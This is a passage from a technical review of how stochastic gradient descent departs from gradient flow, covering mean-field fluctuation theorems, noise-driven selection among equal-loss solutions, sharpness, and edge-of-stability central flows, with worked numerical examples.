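
where ε is the error in the label. This is the recursion from the one-weight example in the first section. With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the long-run variance of the output is 0.053, whether the network has ten neurons or ten million. If each neuron had its own independent error, the variance would be 0.053/N. And if the step were η = 1/N, the variance would be about 1/(2N), so even shared noise would vanish.

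The noise in the MNIST experiment was probably shared too. In the kind of network the theorems cover, neurons with the same weights receive the same gradients from each batch, so the million neurons should have moved identically.

Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi (2022) worked out the limit for shared noise in *Conservative SPDEs as fluctuating mean field limits of stochastic gradient descent*. They held the learning rate η fixed as the width N grew, reasoning that real networks are very wide but their learning rates are only moderately small. In this limit, the distribution of neurons stays random and follows a stochastic partial differential equation whose noise has variance proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. The expected squared distance from the deterministic path is at most of order η + 1/N. Width therefore averages away the randomness of the initial weights, but sampling noise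 disappears only if the step per neuron also shrinks or the batch also grows.

### How long the approximation lasts

All these bounds hold up to a chosen training time T, and they usually worsen quickly as T grows. According to Glasgow and colleagues, standard proofs give a bound on the squared error that grows like e^T/N, where N is the width, so the width needed to keep the bound small grows exponentially with training time. At T = 30, e^T is about ten trillion, which makes the bound uninformative for any real network.

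Many of the problems theorists use to study feature learning take much longer than this. In a single-index problem, the answer depends on the input x only through its component along one hidden direction, which the network has to find. In the harder versions, the initial pull towards that direction is so weak that training takes time of order d² or more, where d is the input dimension.

Glasgow and colleagues proved that for such problems the necessary width grows only as a power of d, up to the time the network has learned the answer. Their proof mainly requires that the loss curves upwards around the correct solution, which pulls nearby neurons together, and that a small displacement of one neuron does not affect the others too much on average. The second condition is easier to meet in single-index problems, because a neuron's position error can grow quickly only while the neuron is moving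 quickly.

This removes a serious objection to the mean-field view, but only for certain problems. The finite network in the proof follows gradient flow on a fixed dataset, so the result covers randomness in the initial weights and the choice of data, but not minibatch noise.

### The size and shape of the fluctuations

If steps are proportional to 1/N, a network of finite width should differ from the limit by an amount of order 1/√N, like any average of N random quantities. A central limit theorem describes these differences more fully. It concerns the rescaled deviation

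√N (μ_t^N − μ_t),

where μ_t^N is the histogram of weights in a network with N neurons.

Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2022), in *Law of large numbers and central limit theorem*, proved such a theorem for minibatch SGD on fresh data. They showed that larger batches reduce the noise that drives the deviations. They also studied training that adds independent random noise to each weight at every step. In one example, noise of size N^{−3/4} made the variance of the deviations grow without bound as training went on. Noise too weak to change the deterministic limit can therefore still make a finite network's predictions unstable in the long run.

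In June 2026, Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, closed a gap in that proof and found the distribution of the deviations explicitly. It is Gaussian with mean zero. For the prediction at an input x, N times the variance approaches

V₀(x) + (α²/B) I(x).

The first part comes from the initial weights and the second from the random batches. To compute them, one solves an equation backwards from the end of training. Its solution gives how a neuron with weights w at an earlier time s affects the final prediction. V₀ is the variance of this effect over random initial weights, and the term I adds up the variance that the choice of examples contributes at each moment.

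In the network with one weight per neuron, this can be done by hand. Let α = 1, B = 1, and let both the initial weights and the label errors have variance 1. Then N times the variance of the output is

e^{−2t} + (1 − e^{−2t})/2.

At the start of training, all of the randomness comes from the initial weights. At t = 1, the initial weights contribute 0.135 and the examples 0.432. Later the contribution from the initial weights disappears, and only the contribution from the examples remains.

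To check the general formula, Descours and colleagues trained 20,000 networks of 2,000 neurons each to learn the curve y = x³ from noisy examples, in batches of 20. Across the range of inputs, the shape of the predicted variance agreed well with that of the measured variance. They attribute the remaining differences mostly to using a wider trained network in place of the exact mean-field path.

In October 2026, Descours and Lacour extended the result from averages to any sufficiently smooth function of the weight distribution, such as the loss. They proved in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* that these functions also have Gaussian deviations of order 1/√N. The proof multiplies the distribution's deviations by the function's derivative, so the function's deviations are smaller than 1/√N when that derivative is zero, as it is for the squared loss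 of a network that already fits perfectly.

### Deeper networks

These theorems apply to networks with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each neuron has a separate connection to every neuron in the next layer, so a distribution of separate neurons no longer describes the whole network. Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics, instead uses kernels that measure how similar a layer's activity is for two inputs, possibly at two different times in training. Other kernels do the same for the gradients.

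Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, start from the fact that these kernels and the network's predictions, written together as q, have a probability proportional to

e^{N S(q)}

over random initial weights, where S is a function that does not depend on N. As N grows, nearly all the probability gathers at the peak of S. If S is lower by 0.01 at some other point, a network of width 1,000 is e^{10}, or about 22,000, times less likely to be near that point than near the peak. In the limit q is no longer random.

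The shape of the peak gives the first correction. The covariance of q is Σ/N, where Σ is the inverse of the curvature of −S at the peak, so runs differ less when the peak is sharper. This expansion remains valid when features change a lot, unlike earlier expansions around the kernel limit.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on 1,000 two-layer networks with 256 neurons, each trained on a single example. The variance of the training error rose at first, then fell to zero as the networks fitted the example. The variance of the prediction on a new input levelled off above zero, so networks with the same predictions on the training data can still differ on other inputs. Stronger feature learning reduced this variation. The theory also matched the results at large learning rates, where its equations can include finite steps instead of assuming gradient flow.

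The expansion breaks down when there is a lot of data. In a two-layer linear network of width N trained on P unrelated examples, the variance of the total training error grows like P/N, and the first correction fails once P is comparable to N. Most real training sets have many more examples than a layer has neurons, though real examples are related to one another. The theory also covers only the randomness of the initial weights, not minibatch noise, and is derived at the level of rigour usual in physics.

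### Runs that part ways

A Gaussian distribution has a single peak, so Gaussian deviations around one path cannot describe a training recipe whose runs end in two different places. An example is the two-valley loss from the first section, (θ² − 1)²/4, with θ now summarising a whole network, for example by measuring how much more it relies on one of two equally useful features than on the other. If the initial distribution favours neither feature, the mean-field path starts at θ = 0, on top of the hill between the valleys, and stays there because the slope is zero.

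A finite network starts slightly to one side, at a distance of about 1/√N. Near the hilltop this distance grows like e^t. With 10,000 neurons it starts at 0.01 and reaches order one at about t = 4.6. With 100 million neurons it reaches order one at about t = 9.2. After that, every run moves toward −1 or +1, while the deterministic path stays at 0 and the Gaussian theory gives a bell curve centred on 0 that keeps widening.

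This is consistent with the limit theorems, which fix the training time first and then let the width grow. They don't guarantee that the randomness averages out in a network of a given width that trains for long enough.

Defenders of the mean-field view can fairly reply that paths balanced exactly on a hilltop are rare. Suppose the path starts at 0.05 and single networks scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1/√N. With 100 neurons, 31% of networks start on the wrong side of the hill and end at −1. With 10,000 neurons, about 3 in 10 million do. Width can therefore make a split very unlikely, and the chance of a failed run does fall with width in the fifth view's clustered-data problems. But in this example the chance of ending at −1 shrinks roughly like e^{−0.00125N}, faster than any power of 1/N, so adding more terms to an expansion in powers of 1/N would never reveal it, even at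 widths where it is large.

The random limit that Gess and colleagues derived avoids this weakness because its noise acts throughout training and can carry some runs into one valley and some into the other.

### Do real networks behave like infinitely wide ones?

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), a team that included two researchers from the golden path study, ran the broadest test in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of many widths using the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of scaling rules that extends the mean-field limit to modern architectures. Because nobody can train an infinitely wide network, they checked whether results stopped changing as width increased and used the widest network as a stand-in for the limit.

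| Task | Network | Training | Width at which results nearly stop changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | ResNet | one pass | 128 channels |
| ImageNet | ResNet | four passes, with heavily altered images | about 512 channels |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

Practitioners use widths like these. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a width of 12,288.

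Besides having similar losses, wide networks gave nearly the same scores to the correct answer on individual test examples. The distribution of activity within layers also converged, as did the attention patterns of the transformers. The infinite-width limit therefore seems to describe the functions that real networks learn, not just their performance.

That limit need not be deterministic. Under μP the best learning rate changes little with width, so the step per neuron does not shrink as it does in the deterministic regime. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even the small fluctuations in loss due to batch noise matched across widths. If widening had averaged that noise away, the fluctuations should have faded in the wider networks. Their persistence is consistent with a limit that still depends on the batches.

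On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the agreement also weakened as training went on. Narrow networks followed the wider ones at first and then fell behind, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up. To find the cause, Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks that differed only in their initial weights, which removes most of the random variation between seeds. The average of many narrow networks was still clearly worse than a single wide network, so random variation alone does not explain the difference. On the harder tasks, this systematic gap was much larger than the variation between seeds.

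Part of the explanation may be that narrow networks learn more slowly. Vyas and colleagues found, in a simplified model and in trained ResNets, that more of the task lies in slow-to-learn directions when the network is narrower. Bordelon and Pehlevan saw a similar effect in six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where averages of eight narrow networks trained more slowly than averages of eight wide ones.

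A correction of this kind is compatible with the mean-field view, since the expansion in 1/N includes a systematic shift as well as random variation. But the expansion predicts that late in training, a narrow network's extra loss is proportional to 1/N. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the extra loss followed a power of N very closely, but the exponent differed between the tasks and was far from 1. So the losses appear to approach a limit, but existing theory does not explain how. The matching loss curves that Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 also suggest regular behaviour across scales, but they compare rescaled losses, not the predictions of networks trained for the same time.

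Training repeatedly on the same data weakened the agreement further. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many epochs on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, test error converged as width increased, but training error kept changing even in the widest networks. With 50,000 images and half of the labels wrong, test results also differed between widths, and networks with different initial weights varied much more than they did with clean labels. Some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wide ones.

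## The view that noise chooses among solutions with equal loss

The case for this view is easiest to see in a network that only has to copy its input. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied several such networks. The smallest multiplies its input x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. The label is x plus random noise ε, and both x and ε have variance 1. The expected loss is

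L = (w₁w₂ − 1)² + 1.

The final 1 comes from the label noise, which no network can predict, so every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 has the lowest possible loss. These pairs all give the same function. They form a curve through (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), and a matching curve where both weights are negative.

Gradient flow stops where it first meets the curve, because the gradient of L is zero there. SGD also reaches the curve quickly, but then drifts slowly along it and settles at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on the starting weights.

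### Why SGD keeps moving

The gradient of L is zero on the curve, but the gradients of single examples are not. The loss on one example is ℓ = (y − w₁w₂x)², and on the curve the error y − w₁w₂x is just ε. The slopes with respect to the two weights are then

−2εxw₂ and −2εxw₁.

They average to zero over many examples. Their squares do not, and since ε²x² averages to 1, the expected squared length of the gradient is

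E‖∇ℓ‖² = 4(w₁² + w₂²) = 4(w² + 1/w²),

where w stands for w₁. At w = 2 this is 17. Its minimum is 8, at w = 1 and w = −1, which are the two places where SGD settles.

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, give a formula that explains the drift directly. It applies to any loss that depends on two weights only through their product. Let g be the slope of the batch's loss with respect to that product. One step changes w₁ by −ηgw₂ and w₂ by −ηgw₁. In the difference of the squares, the terms proportional to η cancel, and what remains is exactly

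(1 − η²g²)(w₁² − w₂²).

Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, but each SGD step shrinks it a little, as long as g is not zero and the steps are not too large. In the copying task with one example per batch, g = −2εx on the curve, and g² averages 4. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Arditi and colleagues used, the difference shrinks by an average of 0.04% per step, so it halves about every 1,700 steps.

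The formula also shows that finite steps alone are not enough to produce movement along the curve. Full-batch gradient descent takes finite steps too, but its g is zero on the curve, so it stops there. SGD would also stop there if the labels had no noise.

### The entropic loss

Most networks have no such exact formula. Arditi and colleagues therefore use a more general approximation, which takes two steps to derive.

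The first step is backward error analysis, which looks for a smooth equation that lands where a finite step lands. Write g now for the full gradient ∇L and H for the matrix of second derivatives. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights from θ to

θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg,

up to terms of order η³. The last term appears because the gradient changes along the way. A step of gradient descent goes to θ − ηg instead. To remove the difference, add a small penalty ηR to the loss. This moves the endpoint by −η²∇R, so the penalty has to satisfy ∇R = Hg/2, and R = ‖∇L‖²/4 does. Gradient descent therefore closely follows gradient flow on

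L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

In the one-weight example from the first section, ten steps of gradient descent took the weight from 1 to 0.349, while gradient flow gave 0.368. Gradient flow on the modified loss gives e^{−1.05} ≈ 0.350.

The second step applies the same correction to the loss ℓ_B of each minibatch and averages over batches. The result is the entropic loss:

F = L + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ_B‖² = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) E‖∇ℓ − ∇L‖².

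The last term is the variance of the gradient. The penalty has the same form as the one Geiping and colleagues added to full-batch training to replace minibatch noise. On the curve of the copying task, L is constant and its gradient is zero, so the penalty reduces to (η/B)(w² + 1/w²), which has minima at w = 1 and w = −1. With one example per batch, gradient flow on F shrinks w₁² − w₂² at a rate of 4η per unit of time, which agrees with the exact formula for SGD.

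The approximation has less support for larger networks. Arditi and colleagues use F to predict where SGD will settle and then check the predictions by experiment, but they do not prove that SGD converges to the minimizers of F.

### Larger copying networks

When the input has d components, the two weights become matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by I + W, where W contains the trainable weights and the identity matrix I represents a connection that passes the input on unchanged. Any invertible first layer gives a solution if the second layer is its inverse.

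The label noise can now be stronger in some directions than in others. Let λ be its variance in one direction, scaled so that the average over directions is 1. If the first layer stretches that direction by a factor a and the second undoes this, the direction adds an amount proportional to

a² + λ/a²

to the penalty. This is smallest when a = λ^{1/4}. If one direction has 16 times the noise variance of another, the first layer should stretch it twice as much. These stretch factors are the singular values of the layer.

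If the noise is equally strong everywhere, every stretch factor should be 1, which makes the layer a rotation or a reflection. Arditi and colleagues trained 16-dimensional networks from 16 seeds for two million steps, and all the learned layers came close to being rotations or reflections. The noise fixed how much each layer stretched its input but not which rotation it applied, because the penalty does not favour any particular rotation. Most of the layers were far from the identity matrix, and adding weight decay brought them close to it.

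With uneven noise, the singular values closely followed the fourth-root law in five runs. In a three-layer network, the law predicts fourth roots in the first layer, equal stretching in the middle, and inverse fourth roots in the last, and six runs matched this prediction. The average error in the predicted matrix ranged from 0.5% to 4.8% across nine combinations of learning rate and batch size.

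More surprisingly, the predicted outcome depends on how the weights are parameterized. Suppose each W is a product AB of two trainable matrices. The network can compute the same functions as before, but the gradient for A now contains B as a factor, and the gradient for B contains A. When both are zero, every single-example gradient is zero, and so is the penalty. Training should therefore shrink A and B to zero.

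The table shows how much the layers add to their input, relative to the input's size, after 800,000 steps with even noise. Each figure is an average over six runs.

| How W is written | Linear layers | Layers with a ReLU nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| As a product AB | 0.0016 | 0.0028 |

The linear networks in both rows started out copying perfectly, so gradient flow would not have moved them at all.

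The predictions were less accurate when the inputs were also uneven, along directions not aligned with those of the noise. Smaller learning rates did not remove the error, so the higher powers of η that the entropic loss omits probably did not cause it. Arditi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

All of these networks trained on fresh data, as the golden path hypothesis assumes. The results are consistent with that hypothesis as a claim about functions, because noise changed which weights computed the function but not the function itself. Noise can select between predictions only when several functions fit the training data equally well, which is usually the case when the dataset is small.

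### Sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks

If a model predicts y as Σβ_i x_i and has more features x_i than training examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients β fit the examples exactly. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient is a product of two weights, β_i = u_iv_i. The network can represent only linear functions, but factoring the coefficients this way affects which exact fit training finds.

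Earlier work had shown that the fit reached by gradient flow minimizes a penalty that depends on α, the size of the starting weights. When α is small, the penalty is close to a multiple of Σ|β_i|, which favours sparse solutions (those with few nonzero coefficients). When α is large, it is close to a multiple of Σβ_i², which favours solutions that spread the prediction over many features.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, added noise using an SDE whose random term imitates that of SGD closely. In particular, the noise disappears as the training loss goes to zero. They proved that, if the learning rate is small enough, training very probably ends at the solution that gradient flow would have reached from smaller starting weights. The starting size for feature i is in effect

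α_i exp(−2ηh_i ∫L dt),

where h_i is the average square of that feature and the integral adds up the training loss over the whole run. For instance, if h_i = 1 and η∫L dt = 1, the effective starting size is about 14% of the real one. A run whose loss falls slowly has a larger integral and ends at a sparser solution.

Here, SGD noise affects the outcome while the loss is still falling, earlier than the drift in the copying task. The labels have no noise, so SGD stops moving once it fits the data.

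Pesme and colleagues compared SGD with gradient descent on a problem with 40 examples and 100 features, five of which mattered. SGD found a better solution from every starting size they tested. They then computed the effective starting size from one SGD run and started gradient descent from that size, and it converged to about the same solution as SGD. A deterministic method can therefore reproduce the effect of the noise, but only with a starting size that depends on the SGD run.

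Adding artificial noise to the labels strengthens the effect, because the variance of that noise adds to the loss inside the integral. Too much label noise slows training badly or prevents it from converging. The proof also requires the random steps to lie in the span of the training examples, so it would not hold if the noise were equally strong in every direction.

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) analyses SGD with real minibatches and finite steps instead of the SDE. Whenever training converges to an exact fit, that fit nearly minimizes the same kind of penalty. The effective starting size depends on the sum of the squared batch gradients over the run, each multiplied by the squared step size η². With small steps this sum is negligible, so SGD and full-batch gradient descent both end close to the gradient flow solution.

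In a test with 20 examples and 30 features, three of which mattered, raising the learning rate improved SGD's solution but made that of full-batch gradient descent worse. At the start of training, the full-batch gradient is largest for the features that matter. Those features therefore get the smallest effective starting sizes, and the penalty is heaviest on the coefficients that the network should learn. Single-example gradients are about the same size for every feature, so SGD's penalty is spread evenly across them.

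Large steps cause training to depart from gradient flow even without noise, so noise does not explain the whole departure. In this model, noise determines whether the departure is helpful or harmful.

### Collapse to simpler subnetworks

SGD cannot leave some arrangements of weights, whatever batches it draws. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, along with its bias, every batch gives that neuron a zero gradient, at least for common activation functions such as ReLU. Two neurons in a layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights also stay identical. In both cases the network behaves as if it had one fewer neuron. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse* that noise can pull SGD into such arrangements from nearby.

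Their main example uses the two-valley loss from the first section, (θ² − 1)²/4, but makes the noise proportional to θ, with strength ζθ, so it vanishes on the hilltop at zero. Near the hilltop, a random step multiplies θ by a random factor instead of adding to it, so the noise pulls θ towards zero. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original value.

More exactly, the logarithm of θ changes near zero at an average rate of

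1 − ζ²/2.

The 1 comes from the slope of the hill, which pushes θ outwards. Gradient flow takes θ to +1 from any positive start. But if ζ² is greater than 2, the logarithm of θ falls without limit, so θ goes to zero and every run ends on the hilltop. With the constant noise of the first section, runs crossed the hilltop and ended in different valleys.

For a general loss L with a trap at θ = 0, the condition for collapse is

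L″(0) + D″(0)/2 > 0,

where D(θ) is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. D is proportional to η/B, so a higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes collapse more likely. This goes further than choosing among solutions with equal loss, since the noise can hold the network at a point where the training loss is higher than at others nearby.

Chen and colleagues argue that this effect of noise can improve performance on new data. In a simplified two-layer linear network, SGD fails to learn a mode of strength s whenever s < ηζ²/2. The weakest modes in a training set mostly reflect errors in the labels, so it is better not to learn them. When the learning rate drops later in training, some of these modes can start to grow again, but this takes longer the closer to zero they have been pushed. This could explain why it helps to keep a high learning rate for some time after the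 loss has stopped improving.

They looked for the same pattern in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In several layers, they found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights and matching outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps, but networks that stayed at the high learning rate for longer had fewer distinct neurons and, after the rate dropped, higher test accuracy.

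These networks became simpler, but noise may not have been the cause. A higher learning rate makes the steps larger as well as noisier, and these comparisons do not separate the two effects. Gradient flow would move away from a trap wherever the loss curves downwards, but the loss may curve upwards near some traps, and gradient flow would approach those even without noise.

### One-way drops in rank

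Matrix completion means filling in a table from a few known entries, for example to predict how customers would rate products they have not tried. It is possible only if the full table has a simple structure, usually a low rank, meaning that every row combines the same few patterns. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) trained deep linear networks on this task with a penalty on the size of the weights.

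With three or more layers, the penalized loss has separate local minima at different ranks. A small enough penalty avoids the minima whose rank is too low, which do not fit the known entries. Minima whose rank is too high fit the known entries but can get the missing ones wrong. Gradient flow and gradient descent both stay at whichever minimum they reach.

Wang and Jacot proved that SGD can move from a higher rank to a lower one but never back, if the penalty and the learning rate are small enough. If SGD happens to draw known entries from only some of the columns for many steps in a row, the other columns receive no signal from the data, and the penalty shrinks them towards zero. Once a pattern is very weak, the penalty outweighs the tiny data gradient along it, so the pattern cannot grow back.

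The simplest noise model, which adds Gaussian noise of constant strength, predicts instead that noise can always carry the weights back to a higher rank and that the time spent at each minimum depends on its loss rather than its rank.

In Wang and Jacot's experiment on a two-by-two matrix with a missing entry, the rank of the learned matrix dropped after about 2,000 steps. To see what the network had learned at each stage, they copied it at different times and finished training the copies with a smaller penalty and learning rate. Only the copies made after the drop got the missing entry right.

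The proof gives only a very weak guarantee of such a drop. For two columns, the unlucky sequence of draws has a probability of about (1/2)^T, where T is roughly 1/(penalty strength × learning rate). In this experiment T is about 50 steps, so the probability is about 10⁻¹⁵. The drop after 2,000 steps must therefore have happened in some much more likely way.

In another test, the drop in rank also came at different times in different runs. It occurred within 5,000 steps in all five four-layer networks, but in none of the five three-layer networks. If training had stopped partway through, only some of the four-layer networks would have dropped in rank.

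Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average wait "can easily be absurdly large". Their proof also assumes independent draws. With shuffled data, the required sequence of draws would have to fit inside one epoch, which may be impossible. Under the theorem, SGD eventually reaches rank one or lower, even when the true rank is higher, so training has to end while the rank is correct.

### Does noise favour flat solutions?

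In the best-known version of this view, noise leads SGD to flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and these minima do better on new data. Much theory and experiment supports this, but measurements also show that sharpness often rises during training. The confusion is partly due to differences in initial sharpness. If SGD always ended at the same sharpness, whether sharpness rose or fell during a run would depend on its initial value.

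In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) remove this problem by calculating the final sharpness exactly for a deep linear network with noisy labels. They assume that SGD minimizes the entropic loss in the limit of small steps, and they mostly measure sharpness by the sum of all the curvatures instead of the largest one.

The copying task shows why flatness and low gradient variance can differ. For a direction that the first layer stretches by a, the contributions are proportional to

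a² + 1/a² for sharpness, and a² + λ/a² for gradient variance.

The first is smallest at a = 1 and the second at a = λ^{1/4}. The label noise does not enter the sharpness, but it does affect where SGD settles. The two minima coincide in every direction only if the noise is equally strong in all of them. For a two-layer network that copies two numbers, the formula Xu and colleagues derived gives:

| Noise variance in one output relative to the other | Sharpness of SGD's solution relative to the flattest |
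|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 18 |

They proved that SGD's solution is the flattest one if and only if the label noise is even across outputs. Otherwise, the sharpness grows with the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, at least as fast as the ratio's square root and at most in proportion to it. The sharpness can therefore be arbitrarily high, even though much flatter solutions fit just as well.

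Xu and colleagues tested whether minibatch noise caused the rise in sharpness by switching a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training. The sharpness stopped rising after the switch. Uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The effect levelled off when the noise was extremely uneven, which Xu and colleagues attribute to very slow convergence.

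Earlier proofs that label noise favours flat solutions can still be correct. Xu and colleagues point out that those proofs cover networks with a single output, so the noise cannot differ between outputs. With several outputs, flatness appears to be a data-dependent side effect of low gradient variance.

In language, for example, the noise is probably very uneven, since common words like "the" are often easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Xu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why transformers become sharper during training, but that remains a conjecture. Their theory also covers only small learning rates and does not account for the other kinds of sharpening that occur in full-batch gradient descent and gradient flow.

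### Where the evidence is thin

Most of the proofs behind this view concern small models, usually linear ones, and depend on label noise or repeated data. Label noise matters because it keeps single-example gradients from vanishing at the lowest loss. A classifier that fits clean labels almost perfectly has very little gradient noise to move it among solutions with equal loss.

Repeated data also matters because, with unlimited fresh data, essentially one function has the lowest expected squared loss, so noise can determine only which weights implement it. This is the case in the deep linear networks that Corlouer and colleagues studied.

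*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) describes a linear problem where SGD uses each example once and ends far from the solution that gradient flow would reach on the same examples. The difference comes from taking large steps in a single pass. It does not come from noise selecting among solutions with equal loss, because SGD fits the training examples much worse than gradient flow does. In this problem, one input direction carries the answer and the many others are irrelevant. With 50,000 irrelevant directions and 500 training examples, the exact fit that gradient flow finds has a test error of 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best combination of training examples could do as well with only about 15 of them, and one pass of SGD with a large learning rate comes within a logarithmic factor of the best.

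The drift along the valley floor can also be slow. In the copying task, it takes a number of steps proportional to B/η², so halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps. Some of those small networks trained for two million steps. Many practical recipes stop much sooner or lower the learning rate during training, so noise may move the weights only part of the way to the solution that the theory predicts.

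## The view that corrected equations can account for step size and noise

On this view, gradient flow's failures are a reason to write a better deterministic equation, one that includes the effects of finite steps and noise. The entropic loss is one attempt, but its correction is too small when the loss curves sharply. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tested its full-batch form, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², on real networks. This form was slightly more accurate than gradient flow at first but failed once the curvature became high, which is when most of gradient flow's error arises.

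### The stability limit

On the quadratic loss hθ²/2 from the first section, each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a curvature of h = 19, the factor is −0.9, so θ jumps across the minimum at every step but lands a little closer to it. With h = 21, the factor is −1.1, and θ lands further away each time. The table gives the distance from the minimum in both cases, starting from θ = 1.

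| Curvature | Gradient descent, 10 steps | Gradient descent, 50 steps | Gradient flow, same time as 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.000000006 |
| 21 | 2.6 | 117 | 0.0000000008 |

The threshold between the two cases is h = 2/η, which is 20 here. Gradient flow has no such threshold and converges faster in the sharper valley.

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a network's loss changes as it trains. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) documented two regularities in how sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, changes during full-batch training. Sharpness rises steadily until it reaches 2/η, a phase called progressive sharpening. It then hovers around that value, at the "edge of stability", while the loss keeps falling unevenly.

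Gradient descent follows gradient flow closely until the sharpness nears 2/η, then departs from it. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) show in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* that gradient flow continues into sharper regions, and that its sharpness levels off only as the loss approaches zero. Sharpness rises more for deeper networks and larger datasets. The cause of this rise is only partly understood, and the theories below take it as given.

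### How training stays at the limit

Two weights are enough to show why training does not blow up. Let the loss be

L = sx²/2 − 2s.

The curvature in the x direction is s, and the second term makes the loss fall as s rises, which imitates progressive sharpening. (This loss has no minimum, so it can only represent a stretch of training.) With η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent gives

x → (1 − 0.1s)x and s → s + 0.1(2 − x²/2).

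Suppose x starts small and s starts at 15. x changes sign at every step, but at first |x| shrinks and s rises by about 0.2 per step. When s passes 20, |x| begins to grow. Once |x| exceeds 2, x²/2 is greater than 2, so s falls. After s drops below 20, |x| shrinks and the cycle begins again. Under gradient flow, x decays toward zero and s rises indefinitely.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same feedback operates for general losses. Let u be the direction of sharpest curvature, S the sharpness, and x the displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

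∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S(θ).

The middle term changes sign with x and produces the bouncing. The last term depends on x², so it never changes sign, and a step against it lowers the sharpness. If training would otherwise raise the sharpness at rate α, and the squared length of ∇S is β, the two effects balance when x² = 2α/β. In the example, α = 2 and β = 1, so they balance at x = ±2.

The bouncing has to grow from some initial displacement. According to Damian and colleagues' equations, a smaller initial displacement leads to larger swings, because the sharpness has longer to climb before the bouncing is strong enough to bring it down. Yoo and colleagues found that in a tiny linear network, the sharpness at which the drop began depended on the computer's numerical precision, and at high precision the loss could blow up instead of recovering. Rounding errors probably supplied the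 initial displacement, even though the training was nominally deterministic.

Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to a constrained path, which reduces the loss as fast as possible while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof covers about 1/(η√α) steps and assumes that only one direction has reached the limit. They tested the theory on small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer transformer that classified sentence sentiment. Gradient descent stayed near the constrained path throughout training but kept moving further from gradient flow. Some runs, especially those with logistic loss, needed a more general version of the equations.

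### Following the average path

In most training runs, several directions reach the limit, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by predicting only the average path. Over a few bounces the average of x is zero but the average of x², written σ², is not. The averaged gradient is therefore

∇L + ½σ²∇S.

They choose σ² to keep the sharpness at exactly 2/η, which gives σ² = 2α/β. They call the resulting equation the central flow. In the two-weight example, the central flow holds x at 0 and s at 20, with σ² = 4.

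When several directions are at the limit, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Three conditions determine Σ: no curvature may rise above 2/η, oscillations may occur only in directions already at the limit, and no variance may be negative. Before any direction reaches the limit, Σ is zero and the central flow is the same as gradient flow.

The equation also predicts that the oscillations increase the loss by the sum of their variances divided by η. In the example, this is 4/0.1 = 40, which equals sx²/2 at s = 20 and x = ±2.

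Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally and relied on experiments to support it. They trained three image classifiers (a plain convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) on part of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) on an artificial sorting task. The weights generally stayed much closer to the central flow than to gradient flow, and the networks' predictions and smoothed loss curves usually matched those of the central flow. In one run of the vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature along one direction reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900, and the curvature along a second reached it at about step 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow through both changes.

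The central flow's accuracy declined at larger learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU or other non-smooth components. It was also generally lower with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, than with squared error. The networks were small because calculating the central flow takes a lot of computation.

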